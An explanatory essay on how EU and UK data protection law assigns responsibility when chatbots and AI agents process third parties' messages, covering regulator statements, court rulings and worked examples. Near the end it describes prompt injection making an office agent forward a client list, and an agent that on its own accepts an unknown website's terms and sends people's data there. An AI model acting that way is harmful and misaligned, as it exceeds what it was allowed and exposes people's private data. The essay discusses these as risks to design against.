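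The disagreement has little effect on how the law treats Ben's prompt before it is used for training. The EDPB wrote that the GDPR applies to personal data collected while a model is in use, even if the model itself is anonymous. The Hamburg paper is consistent with this, so a provider cannot escape its duties for the prompt by showing that its model stores no personal data. Where the two conflict, the EDPB's opinion has more weight, because regulators are supposed to take "utmost account" of it, whereas the Hamburg paper was only a contribution to a debate.

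The opinion makes it harder to justify training on Anna's message than on Ben's own words. The Board distinguishes between data that a controller collects from the person concerned and data that it gets elsewhere, and one prompt can contain both. A company that relies on legitimate interests must consider what people can reasonably expect, based on factors such as whether they have any relationship with the company, whether the data were public, and the context in which the company obtained them. Anna has no relationship with OpenAI and wrote to one friend about her health, while Ben has at least had the chance to read the privacy policy and find the training setting.

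The Board left health data and other special category data out of its analysis, but recalled a 2023 ruling of the Court of Justice in a case between Meta and the German competition authority. It held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data as one block and cannot separate them when it collects them, the prohibition in Article 9 covers the whole block unless an exception applies. Because a prompt usually arrives as one block, a provider that is a controller could not avoid the prohibition on the ground that Anna's illness was only one line in a long message about dinner plans.

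### The Italian fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, might have ruled on some of these questions. Its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), which ended its investigation, traces the case to press reports about a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. Ten days after the bug, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It lifted the ban in April on conditions. The ban had a lasting effect on users' inputs. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice and a way to opt out of training within weeks.

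In the final decision the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) reports that the Garante found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, had not properly informed users, had not reported a data breach to the Garante, lacked age checks, and had not carried out an earlier information campaign.

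Only the findings on training and information bear on what people type, and they concern people in Ben's position more than people in Anna's. The finding on training was that OpenAI had not shown it had identified a legal basis before it began training. This leaves open which basis would cover a friend's message. The finding on information rested on Articles 12 and 13. Article 13 covers data collected from the person concerned, while a company that receives Anna's data from Ben would have to inform her under Article 14.

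OpenAI appealed, and in March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the Garante was no longer competent to make it. The GDPR's "one-stop shop" gives one authority the lead on processing that affects several countries, normally the authority in the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete before that date. The court disagreed because the case was still pending when the Irish authority took over and the Garante should have transferred it.

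The court did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* emphasises. The annulment therefore does not mean that the training was lawful, but it does mean that the Garante's findings no longer have legal force. The Garante had already sent the Irish authority its files on the violations it regarded as continuing, so any decision on how ChatGPT handles prompts today is likely to come from Ireland.

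### Ben's pasted message, operation by operation

The table assumes that Ben pastes Anna's message into ChatGPT at home and asks for a considerate reply. He uses the ordinary consumer service and connects nothing else to it. No court has ruled on such a case, so "largely settled" means that the Court's reasoning and the regulators' views lead to the same answer.

| Operation | OpenAI's role | Ben's role | Settled or disputed |
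|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the message to OpenAI | Probably a controller, jointly with Ben, because it also collects prompts for its own purposes | Arguably a controller, but exempt | Disputed |
| Generating the reply | Controller by its own account, at least for Ben's data, but arguably a processor for Anna's | Arguably a controller, but exempt | Disputed |
| Keeping the chat and remembering facts from it | Controller, since it sets the periods and the exceptions | Can delete chats and memories | Largely settled |
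| Monitoring for misuse | Controller | None | Largely settled |
| Choosing advertisements from the chat | Controller | Can change settings or pay for a plan without them | Largely settled |
| Training on the chat | Controller | Can switch it off | Role largely settled, legal basis for Anna's data disputed |
| Keeping and using the trained model | Controller if someone could obtain Anna's data from it | None | Disputed between the Hamburg DPA and the EDPB, whose view has more weight |
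| Sending the reply to Anna or a friend | None | Exempt | Largely settled |

If the reply contains a wrong guess about Anna's illness, OpenAI's duty to keep data accurate applies. The Taskforce accepted that chatbots make things up and wanted providers to warn users of this. According to GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, the Taskforce also noted that OpenAI suggested erasing wrong information that it could not correct for technical reasons. OpenAI says in its current policy that it will consider requests for correction or removal from people who notice false information about themselves, but Anna will not notice a guess that only Ben has read.

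The hardest question is whether OpenAI is a controller of Anna's data when it receives Ben's message and writes the reply. One reason to think so is that the Court of Justice assigns responsibility separately for each operation. Ben's prompt arrives in a single transmission, and OpenAI calls itself the controller when it uses prompts to answer. It would be odd for OpenAI to be a controller for the part of the prompt about Ben and a processor for the part about Anna.

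OpenAI could still compare itself to an email service, which was not normally responsible for the contents of messages under the 1995 directive. But ChatGPT has to analyse Anna's message to write a reply, and by default OpenAI may later use the message for training.

The comparison is strongest if Ben pays for a plan without advertisements, switches training off and uses a Temporary Chat. OpenAI deletes these chats within 30 days unless it needs to keep them longer for safety or legal reasons. It would still be the controller of the copy it keeps to detect misuse, but keeping that copy is weak evidence that it collects the message for its own purposes.

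If OpenAI is a controller of the message, it still needs an exception under Article 9 for the details of Anna's illness, and none of the legal bases in its privacy policy provides one. The Taskforce required OpenAI to expect personal data in prompts and take responsibility for them, but it did not say that the chatbot must refuse a message like Anna's.

The Court's ruling on blocks of data applies only where the company cannot separate sensitive data from the rest when it collects them, which suggests a way to avoid part of the problem. An app could check Anna's message for health details on Ben's phone and offer to remove them before sending anything. This would work well if Ben wants help with the dinner plans in the message, but badly if he wants to know how to comfort her.

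## Agents connected to private mailboxes: the Irish regulator's intervention of December 2026

Ben chose which message to paste into ChatGPT, but an agent connected to his mailbox chooses which emails to open. He gives permission once, and it covers emails he has forgotten or never read, as well as future ones. If Anna emails him her scan results next month, the agent may open them before he does.

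The agent affects everyone who ever wrote to Ben and everyone they wrote about. Anna once wrote to him about her sister's divorce, so the agent can find that too, although the sister has never contacted Ben. These people cannot protect themselves by being careful with AI. Even if Anna refuses to use it, her emails still reach one provider through Ben's mailbox and perhaps another when a different friend connects an agent.

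Mailbox agents come in two main forms. In one, the company that runs Ben's email service adds an assistant to it. The company already stores Anna's emails, so only its use of them changes. In the other, Ben gives a different company's chatbot access to his email or messaging account, and that company receives Anna's emails for the first time.

Under OpenAI's terms, Ben guarantees that he has all the permissions needed for his input. If "input" includes whatever an agent fetches from a mailbox, this guarantee also expands to cover every person who has ever written to him, and he cannot know whether it is true.

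### The training plans that companies dropped

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. On 4 December 2026, it published the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, after several weeks of talks with global technology companies that it did not name.

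The DPC's first concern was the scale of access, because an agent connected to email or direct messages can reach some of the most private information about a person. The DPC also said that correspondents are "likely to have no knowledge" that someone they write to uses an agent, or that the agent may process their data.

Several of the companies had planned to train their models on data taken from private message services through users' interactions with an agent. The DPC says it has secured clear commitments from them not to. It regards training on private communications as a serious intrusion into the private space of "users and non-users", and as a breach of the GDPR. It will check that the companies keep these commitments, and take further action if necessary.

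The DPC took a less absolute position on special category data, which an agent might also find in places such as a connected health app. Companies may train on such data only if they fully comply with the GDPR, which in practice means finding an exception under Article 9. Several companies have promised not to train on it, and talks on this point continue. If Anna's illness is mentioned in an email to Ben, the stricter position on private communications applies.

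The DPC often works this way, through talks before a product is launched. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Data Protection Commission, 2026), a September report on its supervision of AI, describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, that lets the DPC influence a product's design before processing starts. The report counts about 180 AI products and services that the DPC discussed with companies between 2021 and 2025. It lists agents among the systems supervised, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies. Most of these discussions ended in recommendations.

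The DPC's director of legal affairs told a conference in April that AI accounted for one in four of the regulator's engagements last year, up from one in 35 in 2021, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR remains ‘fundamental’ to AI regulation* (2026). Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* reports that generative AI makes up 79% of that work. The DPC expects more cases involving agents, according to Woollacott's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (2026).

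She also reports that 72% of the supervision team's decisions involved transparency. The DPC told companies to inform people before the processing starts, and said that explaining it later does not make up for failing to do so. It wants notices that are easy to find and concern features people actually use. The provisions it cited include Article 14, which covers people like Anna. A notice that Ben sees when he connects his mailbox does not inform her.

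### What the commitments leave uncertain

The DPC did not say which provision training on private messages would breach. The most likely problem is that companies could not rely on legitimate interests, because people who write privately to a friend do not reasonably expect a company to train on their messages.

A formal decision would have had to set out such reasoning, and a company could have challenged it in court. Commitments are quicker, which matters because it is hard to remove someone's data from a trained model, but outsiders cannot see what the companies promised. Ben does not know whether his provider made a commitment, how long it lasts, or whether "training" covers staff reading the agent's work to improve it. Companies that the DPC does not supervise have made no such promise to it, though the same regulation applies to them.

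The intervention also leaves unclear what happens when Ben copies an email into a chatbot by hand. The DPC stopped companies' plans to train on data they would have obtained through an agent or similar tool. The companies concerned will therefore not train on the news of Anna's illness if Ben's agent finds it in his mailbox, but if he pastes the same email into an ordinary chat, the provider may well train on it unless he has switched training off. The DPC's objection seems to apply equally to both cases, since the email is just as private and Anna knows just as little about how it is used.

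The DPC ends by reminding people of their right to opt out of training, but only account holders can change the settings it recommends. The EU's planned amendments to the GDPR may strengthen the right to object. At the Irish conference, the lawyer Olivia Mullooly referred to a proposal to make this right unconditional where a company relies on legitimate interests to develop AI. Even then, Anna could object only if she knew which of her friends had passed on her emails, and to whom.

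### Other people's data in public posts

Companies have had more success defending training on public posts, even when a post is about someone other than its author. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on what adults had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram, starting on 27 May. It had postponed the same plan a year earlier after objections from the DPC and others. This time Meta added safeguards in response to the DPC's recommendations, and the DPC did not prohibit the training. It asked Meta to report in October on how well the safeguards worked.

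Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association from the Like button case, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction against Meta's AI training on users' posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025 (15 UKl 2/25). According to the judgment text the association published, the judges treated Meta as the controller of the training and accepted legitimate interests as its legal basis. They stressed that anyone could already read the posts and find them through search engines. They thought users had reason to expect such training only from 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement, but people who had posted earlier could still object or make their posts private.

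Only the account holder has these options. Suppose Ben had written publicly on Facebook that Anna was ill. He could object to the use of his post, but she could not, whether or not she had an account. If her employer had posted the news on its own page, nobody could have objected, because Meta did not offer institutions a way to object. The court acknowledged that people in Anna's position could not prevent the use of their data, but still found that Meta's interest prevailed. It took into account that Meta had partly de-identified the data, and that a detail that occurs only once in a huge dataset is unlikely to reappear in a model's answers.

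Article 9 caused more difficulty. The judges were sure the training data would include special category data. They also accepted that the exception for data a person has "manifestly made public" covers only what people post about themselves. Article 9 would therefore seem to prohibit processing Ben's post about Anna's illness, with no exception available.

The court avoided this result by holding that the prohibition first needed "activation", meaning that Anna would have to ask for her data to be removed from the post or the training data, at least where the developer was not looking for sensitive data. The judges relied on a 2019 CJEU ruling (C-136/17), under which the prohibition applies to a search engine only after the person concerned has made a request. They added that EU lawmakers wanted Europe to lead in AI and knew that large models need huge amounts of text, so the lawmakers would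 surely have addressed the issue in the AI Act if Article 9 made such training impossible.

That last argument can also support the opposite conclusion. As the court noted, the AI Act contains an exception that allows the developers of some high-risk systems to use special category data. Since lawmakers wrote only that exception, they may have meant the prohibition to apply everywhere else.

The law firm Freshfields (2025) calls the judgment convincing, but Germany's federal data protection commissioner called it "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. The article also quotes a lawyer who welcomed the result but was unsure that the CJEU would agree with the reading of Article 9. The Cologne judges decided in urgent proceedings, on a summary examination, and wrote that they might have to refer the question to the CJEU if the case went to a full trial.

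The CJEU's judgment in *Russmedia* six months later makes the activation theory harder to defend. It required a marketplace to check advertisements for sensitive data before publishing them, without waiting for a complaint. The case concerned publication, not training, so it does not settle the question, but it shows that a controller's duties under Article 9 do not generally depend on a request.

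Even on the Cologne court's approach, a company would struggle to justify training on email, because the court relied mainly on the posts already being public, and Anna's emails are not. Activation would also be of little use to her. Meta had announced its plan publicly, so someone who feared that friends had posted about them could at least contact Meta. If a friend connects an agent to a mailbox without telling Anna, she would not know which company to contact.

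### Who is responsible when the agent reads Anna's emails?

The DPC limited its statement to training. It did not say who is responsible when an agent reads emails, remembers them or acts on them. It will continue to examine other issues with agents together with the other European authorities. Ben is very probably exempt, because he uses the agent at home for private purposes. The agent cannot be responsible either. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, states in *Data protection and privacy risks* that agents are not legal entities, even if organisations would like to blame them for errors. That leaves the question of the provider's responsibility, which has three possible answers.

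The first view is that the provider acts for Ben and is only a processor. Ben decides why the agent reads his mail, chooses which account to connect and can withdraw access at any time. The provider supplies a tool, much as an email company does. A processor may make technical choices, arguably including how the agent searches a mailbox.

The trouble with this view is that Ben's instructions determine little of what the agent reads. When he asks what time he is having dinner with Anna, he does not tell the agent to open an email about her scan. If the agent reads thirty emails where three would have been enough, that is largely because of how the provider built it. Deciding which personal data to process is normally the controller's job. The provider could strengthen its position by letting Ben limit the agent to certain senders, folders or dates, since he would then make more of that decision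 himself.

The provider might instead be the sole controller. Ben cannot see how the agent searches or where it sends the text, so his influence is limited to choosing a product and giving it a task. This would also give Anna one company to turn to. But the CJEU has held that fairly small contributions can make someone a controller. Fashion ID only embedded a button, and Ben does more, because he connects the account and decides what he wants from it. His exemption frees him from a controller's duties but does not show that he had no part in the decision.

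The third answer is joint control, which fits the CJEU's cases best if the provider has its own purpose for reading the mail. Ben wants help with his correspondence, while the provider may want to learn his habits to personalise its other products or choose advertisements. In that case their decisions complement each other, as those of the Lithuanian health centre and the app developer did, and the agent's reading serves both purposes.

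The choice matters a great deal to Anna:

| Question | Provider acts for Ben | Provider is sole controller | Ben and provider share control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a legal basis for reading her emails? | Nobody, because Ben is exempt | The provider | The provider, for its own part |
| Who needs an exception for her health details? | Nobody | The provider | The provider |
| Who must tell her? | Nobody | The provider, unless an exception applies | Probably the provider, unless an exception applies |
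| Whom can she ask for access or erasure? | Only Ben, as a favour | The provider | The provider |
| Who must keep her emails secure? | The provider | The provider | The provider |

If the provider is a processor, Anna could claim compensation from it only if it broke the rules for processors or departed from Ben's instructions. If it is a controller, she would have much more protection on paper, but the provider would again lack an obvious exception under Article 9 if its agent opened emails about an illness, a church or a love affair. Taken literally, Article 9 would make it almost impossible to offer private individuals in the EU an agent that reads all their mail.

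The DPC described connecting agents to health data as a significant risk and objected to training, but it did not tell companies to stop offering mailbox agents. This is only weak evidence that it considers the agents' reading of mailboxes lawful, because it may not have reached that question yet.

The commitments affect who is responsible. A company that intends to train on Ben's mail has its own reason for collecting it, which is a strong argument that it is a joint controller of the reading. Once it gives up that plan, it can argue more convincingly that it reads the mail only for Ben. Anna is better off because her emails do not end up in a model, but the company may owe her fewer duties when its agent opens them. Its other purposes, such as choosing advertisements, therefore matter more in deciding whether it is a controller.

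### Memory and actions

As with stored chats, the provider is more clearly a controller of the data the agent keeps. Some designs may even copy a whole mailbox into a searchable index before the user has asked anything. The provider has then chosen to process every correspondent's data in case some of it proves useful. It is hard to describe this as carrying out Ben's instructions, or to reconcile it with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which limits processing to the data necessary for its purpose.

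An index can also keep information from emails that have since been deleted. Suppose Anna asks Ben to delete what she wrote about her illness, and he does. If the agent has already stored "Anna is seriously ill" as a fact about his friends, deleting the email may not remove that entry. Ben can correct this only if the provider shows him what the agent has stored.

Responsibility for an action depends more on what Ben asked for. If he tells the agent to forward Anna's email to her brother, he has decided to disclose it, and this is a private matter between friends. It is different if the agent sends the email to someone else by mistake. At the Irish conference, the lawyer Carlo Salizzo compared using an agent to hiring "an untrained, unvetted employee". Employers usually have to answer for what their staff do, but Ben is not an employer, and the GDPR very probably does not apply to him.

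The duty of security helps Anna here because it covers unauthorised disclosure. Whichever of the three answers is right, a provider that lets its agent send private emails to new recipients without asking Ben first may have failed to take appropriate measures. The same is true if a stranger obtains Anna's emails through prompt injection, a known attack that providers have to plan for.

The simplest improvement for Anna would be a line at the end of the agent's first reply telling her which company's system has read her email and where she can object. If the provider is a controller, Article 14 requires it to inform her within a month at the latest, or by the first message if it uses her data to communicate with her. The DPC goes further and demands that she be informed before processing. A provider that does not already run Ben's email service can hardly do this, because it usually learns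 of Anna only by opening her emails.

This would not reach the many people to whom the agent never writes. The provider could email them all, but that would reveal to them that Ben uses an agent, and it would use their addresses for something none of them had asked for. The provider would more likely argue that informing each of them takes disproportionate effort. Article 14 would then require it to protect them in other ways, such as by publishing the information, though Anna would have no particular reason to look for it.

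## Agents used by organisations: what the Spanish, British and Swedish regulators say

When Ben connects an agent to his own mailbox, he is very probably exempt, and Anna can turn only to the provider. If he uses an agent at work, she can also turn to his employer. For example, Ben might work for a small accountancy firm that gives its staff an agent with access to the office calendar, the mailboxes and the web. The firm cannot use the household exemption, and it is a controller because it chose to let the agent handle its clients' data for its own business. It is harder to determine the roles of the agent's provider, the developer of the model inside it, and every outside service the agent contacts while it works.

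Regulators in Spain, the United Kingdom and Sweden have each answered part of this question, and their answers differ.

### Spain: an agent is a means

The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, gives the fullest answer in its 71-page guide of February 2026. It considers an agent one of the means of processing, and using one is never a purpose in itself. An accountancy firm that arranges meetings with its clients is therefore the controller of that processing whether a secretary or an agent makes the arrangements.

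An agent's autonomy does not change this, because the AEPD treats the degree of autonomy as the controller's design decision. It distinguishes four degrees: the agent proposes and a person acts, the two work together, the agent acts once a person approves, or the agent acts while a person only watches. A firm that picks the last option has decided to let emails go out without anyone checking them first. It cannot pass the responsibility on to Ben, since the AEPD counts shifting all responsibility to users or human supervisors among the threats an organisation has to manage.

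The AEPD says that a controller takes part in the design of an agent at least by choosing the system. A small firm that buys a product with a few settings, and leaves the provider to decide how the agent plans its work, has little influence over the design. But the firm also supplies the purpose and the clients' data, so saying that it designed nothing is a weak defence.

For outside services, the authority's method is to ask what role a company would have if a person did the same task without an agent. The organisation then adds whatever extra processing the agent's components cause. If the agent runs entirely on the organisation's own machines, there is nothing more to assess. Otherwise the guide leads to these results:

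| What the agent does | Example | Role of the outside service |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches information that is not personal, without revealing who is asking | Opening hours, share prices | None |
| Sends information that is not personal for processing, without revealing who is asking | Translating a legal text | None |
| Does the same, but the service links the requests to a user in order to do its work | Remembering the context of earlier requests | Processor |
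| Sends personal data for processing as part of the organisation's task | Storing or translating a client's letter | Processor |
| Fetches personal data from another organisation that holds them for its own business | An employee's bill from a car rental company | Separate controller |
| Passes personal data to another organisation that needs them for its own business | A clinic reports treatment costs to an insurer | Separate controller |
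| Runs entirely as another company's service | The agent as a whole | Processor |

Most of this is ordinary data protection law. An insurer needs to know the treatment costs to settle a claim, and it makes no difference whether a clerk or an agent sends them. Providers will like the last row best, but the AEPD gives little argument for it beyond a comparison with a travel agency.

The authority qualifies this result, because a service might use what it receives for purposes unrelated to the organisation, such as model retraining or security. It might also start its own relationship with the user, for instance by asking for consent to something else. Both can be lawful, but starting a relationship is lawful only if the user understands who is asking and the agent cannot give consent without some control. The organisation has to read the terms, check the legal basis and consider alternatives.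 If the risk to people is high, it should also test the service and review incidents that other customers have reported.

The AEPD does not cover the development of models, even where developers train them on data from agents. It also does not cover domestic use. Its scheme would work badly there, because the provider would be only a processor and Anna would have no controller to turn to.

### Britain: the developer has already decided too much

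In August 2024, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, considered in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* who controls personal data when one company develops a model and another uses it. Its answer depended on how the developer releases the model. Customers can get a copy of an open model and run it themselves, but they can use a closed model only through a service that the developer controls.

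After the consultation, the ICO maintained its view that developers of closed models are unlikely to be mere processors when customers use those models. The developer has already chosen the training data, architecture, safeguards and method of distribution. These choices determine how the model will process a customer's data, so the developer and the customer are more likely to be joint controllers.

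Technology companies and trade associations disagreed. Developers accepted that they are controllers while they build a model, but not when someone else uses it, because they thought they had too little influence at that stage. Some respondents also worried that a powerful company might use a joint arrangement to push its duties onto a weaker one, and that requests from affected people might take longer to answer. One technology company thought joint control caused confusion and preferred clear contracts.

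The ICO replied that joint controllers need not share every duty equally, and that a contract cannot override the facts. It advised companies to consider how much the customer knows about the processing and how much control the developer gives the customer. Many respondents had asked for worked examples, but the ICO invited further discussion instead of supplying them.

Every software company decides in advance how its product will handle customers' data, but the maker of a spreadsheet program is not generally considered a controller of the figures people type in. The argument for treating the developer as a controller is stronger for a language model, because the developer's choices affect what the model concludes about a client, not only how the program stores and displays data. The ICO writes that joint control is more likely where both parties have "shared objectives or influence". The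 word "or" makes this test look wider than the one in EU case law, under which a joint controller exerts influence *for its own purposes*.

The ICO has been firm that organisations remain responsible for the AI agents they "develop, deploy or integrate", as it wrote in a January 2026 report, but it has been cautious about everyone else. The report listed the division of roles between controllers and processors among the new difficulties. It set out early thinking, and the ICO asked readers not to treat it as guidance. The ICO has also said that AI agency "does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility" (quoted in Lewis Silkin (2026)). In October Richard Nevinson of the ICO said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

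On the same day, the ICO asked developers, deployers and lawyers how they apply the law to agents. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 37-page document, which covers six themes, including accountability and lawful processing, and sets out what the regulator already expects under each. The answers are due by 20 November 2026 and will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. Until that code appears, the ICO's position on agents is only provisional, although it has a considered position on closed models.

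### Sweden: for whose purpose?

Lawyers and technical experts at Sweden's data protection authority (IMY) advised one company, Eggsplain, for three months in the spring of 2026. Eggsplain sells servers and AI infrastructure, and runs an app store from which customers install AI applications in a server environment of their choice. It builds these applications on other companies' models, which it sometimes fine-tunes, meaning that it trains them further on more specialised data. IMY published its conclusions in June as *Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer* (2026), a report on responsibility for fine-tuned applications.

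A supplier that only distributes an application, and never handles the data its customers put in, normally has no role under the GDPR. If it fine-tunes a model on its own initiative to sell to many customers, it is normally the controller of that training. If it fine-tunes the model for one customer, on that customer's instructions, the customer is normally the controller and the supplier a processor, though the supplier may still choose tools and working methods. The two are joint controllers if they decide together why and how to use the data, for instance in a shared development project. IMY adds that a common commercial interest is not enough to make them joint controllers. This is a useful limit on the Like button ruling, where the Court of Justice gave some weight to both sides' economic interests.

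IMY generally treats the customer as the controller once the customer is using the application, because the customer decides what to use it for, which data sources to connect and what to do with the answers. This role covers personal data that the customer's staff type into prompts. A supplier that runs the technical environment may be a processor. IMY did not discuss agents, but an agent is also an application that a customer connects to its own data sources, so the same reasoning applies unless the agent itself decides which data to use.

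### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the three regulators were considering different kinds of company. The AEPD was advising organisations that use agents, so it asked what duties those organisations have. The ICO was looking at large developers whose customers cannot see inside the model, and IMY at a supplier whose applications may run on the customer's own server. None of the three would be likely to hold a developer responsible if it hands over a model and never sees the data again.

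The three regulators' approaches give different results when an accountancy firm rents an agent built on a closed model. The agent's provider is a processor under the Spanish approach, and probably also under the Swedish one. Under the British approach, the model's developer may well be a joint controller, and by the same logic so may the agent's provider.

IMY follows the EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors, which leave the essential means of processing to the controller. These include which categories of data to use, whose data they are, and how long to keep them. A processor may decide non-essential means, such as which hardware or software to use. A model's architecture looks like software, which favours the developers. But an agent chooses which messages to open, and so whose data and what kind of data the firm processes. If the provider's design determines those choices,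 the provider influences the essential means. The British argument therefore fits agents better than the chatbots for which the ICO first made it.

None of these documents binds a court, and British guidance has no formal weight in the EU. IMY notes that new legislation, judgments or EDPB guidance could change its assessment. Under current EU case law, the Spanish and Swedish answers seem the better starting point for a provider with no purpose of its own, but they become weaker as the agent decides more without the firm's knowledge.

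### Does reuse for training or security decide the matter?

The ICO considers a developer that processes a customer's data for its own purposes to be a controller of that processing, even if the customer benefits too. It rejected the argument, made by some respondents, that developers could be processors when they use a customer's data to improve their own models because the customer gets a better model in return. In an example from IMY that doesn't involve training, a supplier that analyses old support requests to improve its own customer service is normally the controller of the analysis, although customers sent those requests only to have a fault repaired.

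It is less clear whether reuse also makes the provider a controller of the original task, for example when it reads the firm's email to reschedule meetings and later trains on it. IMY assesses each activity separately, so a supplier can be a processor for the task and have a different role in the later processing. *Russmedia* suggests that the provider could be a controller of both, because in that case the wish to exploit the advertisements was already one of the purposes of publishing them. If a provider offers its agent cheaply to obtain office correspondence for training, it has that purpose from the first email. If it trains on a few messages that staff have rated, assessing the two activities separately seems more accurate.

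Processing for security is harder to classify because, as with consumer chatbots, some of it serves the customer and some serves only the provider. The AEPD accepts that legitimate interests can be the legal basis for cybersecurity processing if it is necessary and proportionate, but it also lists security among the purposes that may not be the organisation's own. Using the firm's prompts to build a system that detects abuse by other customers would serve a purpose other than the firm's own.

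A provider that promised never to reuse any data would have a strong claim to be a processor in Spain and Sweden, but in Britain it would still face the ICO's argument about decisions taken in advance.

### "Reschedule the client meetings"

Ben, who will be away on Thursday, tells his firm's office agent to "reschedule the client meetings". The firm rents the agent from a provider, which uses another company's closed model. The firm is the controller throughout, because moving the appointments serves its business and Ben is acting on its behalf.

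The agent first sends the instruction to the model, then sends it whatever it has found at each later step. Under the Spanish scheme, the provider is the firm's processor and the model's developer is a further processor working for the provider. The firm has to authorise the developer's involvement, because Article 28 does not let a processor bring in another without the controller's permission. The British regulator would ask whether the developer is a joint controller.

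The agent next reads the calendar. The company that hosts it already stores the entries as the firm's processor, so this step involves no new company, but the agent's provider now sees the clients' names, telephone numbers and any notes. How much it sees depends on the design. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is invited to an event, where someone could download the whole guest list or simply ask the organiser about that one person. Similarly, the agent could retrieve only Thursday's meetings and next week's free slots.

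The agent then searches the mailbox for clients' preferences. It finds a message in French from Claire Moreau, a self-employed translator, who writes that she cannot come in the mornings because of her dialysis. The firm needs no new legal basis merely because software now does what a secretary did, so long as the agent processes nothing more. The AEPD compares an agent with the administrator who used to book an organisation's travel. But the firm needs to know only that Moreau cannot come in the mornings. If the agent also stores the reason in its memory, the firm is keeping health data it does not need, and it would struggle to find an exception under Article 9.

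The agent calls a translation service to read the message. The text contains personal data and the service translates it for the firm, so the service is a processor and the firm needs a contract with it. A free public translator that keeps texts to improve its product is also a controller for that reuse, and the firm has then disclosed a client's illness to a company that will use the information for its own purposes. If the agent had sent only the words "not in the mornings", with nothing to connect them to anyone, the service would have been neither a processor nor a controller.

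The new appointment is at Ms Moreau's home, so the agent asks a map service how long the journey takes. If it asked only for the travel time between two railway stations, the service would be neither a controller nor a processor. Her street and house number are personal data, because they identify her if she lives there alone, and the firm knows whose address it is in any case. A map company that only calculates the route for the firm is a processor. If it also adds the journey to a profile of Ben or uses it to sell advertising, it is a controller for that use.

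Finally, the agent writes to the clients. One of them is a building company with an online booking page, where the agent enters Ben's name and the subject of the meeting. The company keeps its diary for its own purposes, so it is a separate controller, like the insurer in the Spanish example. If the agent mentions Ms Moreau's dialysis in a message to all the clients, the firm has disclosed her data without authority and must treat this as a personal data breach.

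The firm also has to deal with the data that remains in memories and logs. The AEPD expects organisations to plan from the start for affected people's rights over that data. Ms Moreau, unlike Anna, knows whom to ask for access, and the AEPD notes that a duly justified request could extend to prompts that staff have typed.

### A service that nobody chose

Suppose the building company wants three of its managers at the meeting, and the agent cannot find a time that suits them all. It opens a free polling website that nobody at the company or the provider had thought of, accepts the terms, enters the managers' names and email addresses, and creates a poll called "Tax inquiry".

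The AEPD's table assigns roles by what a service does with the data. In this case, when the agent called the website, nobody knew what the site would do with the data. If the website only runs the poll, it resembles a processor, but no contract binds it to the firm's instructions. If it sends the managers advertising, it is a controller as well. The website's terms describe how it uses the data, but only the agent accepted them, and they may not match what the company does. The firm could not have told the managers who would receive their data or entered the recipient in its records.

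It is also unclear who brought the website in. One view is that the firm did, through its agent, just as it would have if Ben had set up the poll. The other is that the provider did, because its system chose the website while the provider was acting as a processor. In that case, the provider engaged another processor without permission. The EDPB's guidelines treat the choice of who gets access to data as one of the essential means of processing, and a processor that decides essential means itself can become a controller of that processing. The provider therefore has good reason to make the firm decide.

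The firm decides most clearly which services can receive data if it gives the agent a list of permitted ones, one of the measures the AEPD recommends. An agent confined to the list cannot use the polling website without asking someone. A firm that lets its agent use the whole web has arguably decided too, by accepting that the agent will send data to companies the firm has never heard of. I think most regulators would hold the firm responsible for that decision, though it falls short of determining the purposes and means of each operation.

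The AEPD also borrows a rule from cybersecurity that an agent should never combine three features: processing material that outsiders can send it, access to sensitive information, and the power to act without supervision. Its example is an agent that answers email automatically, and Ben's agent fits that description. A stranger could use prompt injection to make it forward the client list. Under the rule, the firm can keep the first two features only if a person approves every action that has an effect inside or outside the organisation. Ben would then have to check each message and the polling website before he went to lunch.

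### Staff who use their own accounts

All of this assumes that Ben uses the firm's agent. If the firm has none, or he finds it slow, he may paste a client's letter into the chatbot on his private account. In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority warned that it had received several reports of data breaches of this kind. In one, a worker at a general practice entered patients' medical data into an AI chatbot, against the practice's rules. In another, an employee of a telecoms company entered a file containing customers' addresses.

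The Dutch authority distinguished these cases from use that the employer allows. An employee who breaks the employer's rules causes a data breach, because the chatbot's provider gains unauthorised access to the data. If the employer permits the use, there is no breach in this sense, but the use is often still unlawful. An employer must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the employer must also tell the people affected. A patient may therefore learn what happened, whereas Anna can't expect to be told when a friend pastes her message at home.

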